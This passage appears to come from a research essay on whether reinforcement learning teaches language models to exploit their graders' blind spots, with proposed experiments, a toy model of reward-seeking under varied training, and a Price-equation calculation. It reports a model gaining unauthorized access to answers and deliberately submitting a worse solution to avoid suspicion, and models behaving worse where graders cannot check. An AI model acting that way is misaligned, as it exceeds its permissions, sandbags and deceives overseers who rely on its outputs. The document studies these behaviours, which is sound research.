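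The same method could test the effect of knowing what the supervisor can check, using different documents. Both copies would read that the grader wants working programs. One would also read that the grader can evaluate Python but not Rust, and the other would read the reverse. If the first copy then wrote worse Rust and the second wrote worse Python, missing correction would be a difficult explanation to defend, because both copies would have started from the same checkpoint with the same history of correction. The documents would have to avoid describing models that behave badly when nobody can check, or the copies might only be imitating those models.

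Højmark and colleagues mention evidence from Anthropic's reports on its own models that bears more directly on blind spots. One model gained unauthorized access to correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. In Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and this difference grew during training. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward. An exploitable environment is one in which the grader misses something, so Fable 5 apparently represented some of its graders' weaknesses. However, the suppression result doesn't show that knowledge of a particular blind spot made the model behave worse there.

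### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning could favor following the grader because that strategy is useful in many environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

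A simple example shows the reason. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 updates equally among N environments. A local rule, such as a trick for one kind of puzzle, benefits only from updates in its own environment. A general strategy also gets one-fifth of the benefit of each update elsewhere. In any one environment, the general strategy then receives the equivalent of

(1,000 / N) × (1 + 0.2(N − 1))

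updates:

| Environments | Updates to the local rule | Equivalent updates to the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 280 |
| 100 | 10 | 208 |

With 100 environments, the general strategy gets about 21 times as much training as the local rule in each environment, although the total amount of training has not changed.

*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy model where skills and the habit of thinking about reward can transfer by different amounts. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely if reward-seeking gives an average advantage in skill and transfers at least as well as the local skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes to become dominant. The model assumes these two conditions. It also treats each answer as either reward-seeking or not, and ignores that skills learned without reward-seeking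 might help a reward-seeker. A reader of the post points out that arithmetic also generalizes widely without being reward-seeking. Variety could equally strengthen a habit of testing edge cases or checking the user's claims.

Varied training could therefore have opposite effects on unchecked inputs. It could improve the model's general skills and expose it to checked inputs closer to the unchecked ones, so that correction spreads further. It could also teach the model to pursue its grader's approval, which would give it less reason to write good Rust if it expects nobody to detect mistakes. Even then, its Rust need not get worse. In a reply to a comment on *Physics of RL*, its author notes that a reward-seeker might behave well because it does what a good grader would reward if one were present.

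*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, that could help track such changes on Rust prompts without Rust labels. Let s be 1 if an answer shows a trait, such as reasoning about the grader, and 0 otherwise. Let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of ω is 1, so the change in the trait's frequency is

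ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

If 20% of answers show the trait and an update makes each of them 1.5 times as likely, their share rises to 30%. This calculation measures how much the trait spreads, but not whether it makes the Rust code worse.

To separate the effects of variety, researchers could train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, keeping total training and the amount of Python correction the same, and then give each copy the two descriptions of its reviewer. If variety only helps the correction carry over to Rust, Rust errors should fall and the descriptions should make no difference. If it also makes the model exploit its reviewer's blind spots, the difference in behavior between the two descriptions should grow with the number of environments, even if the model's Rust improves overall.
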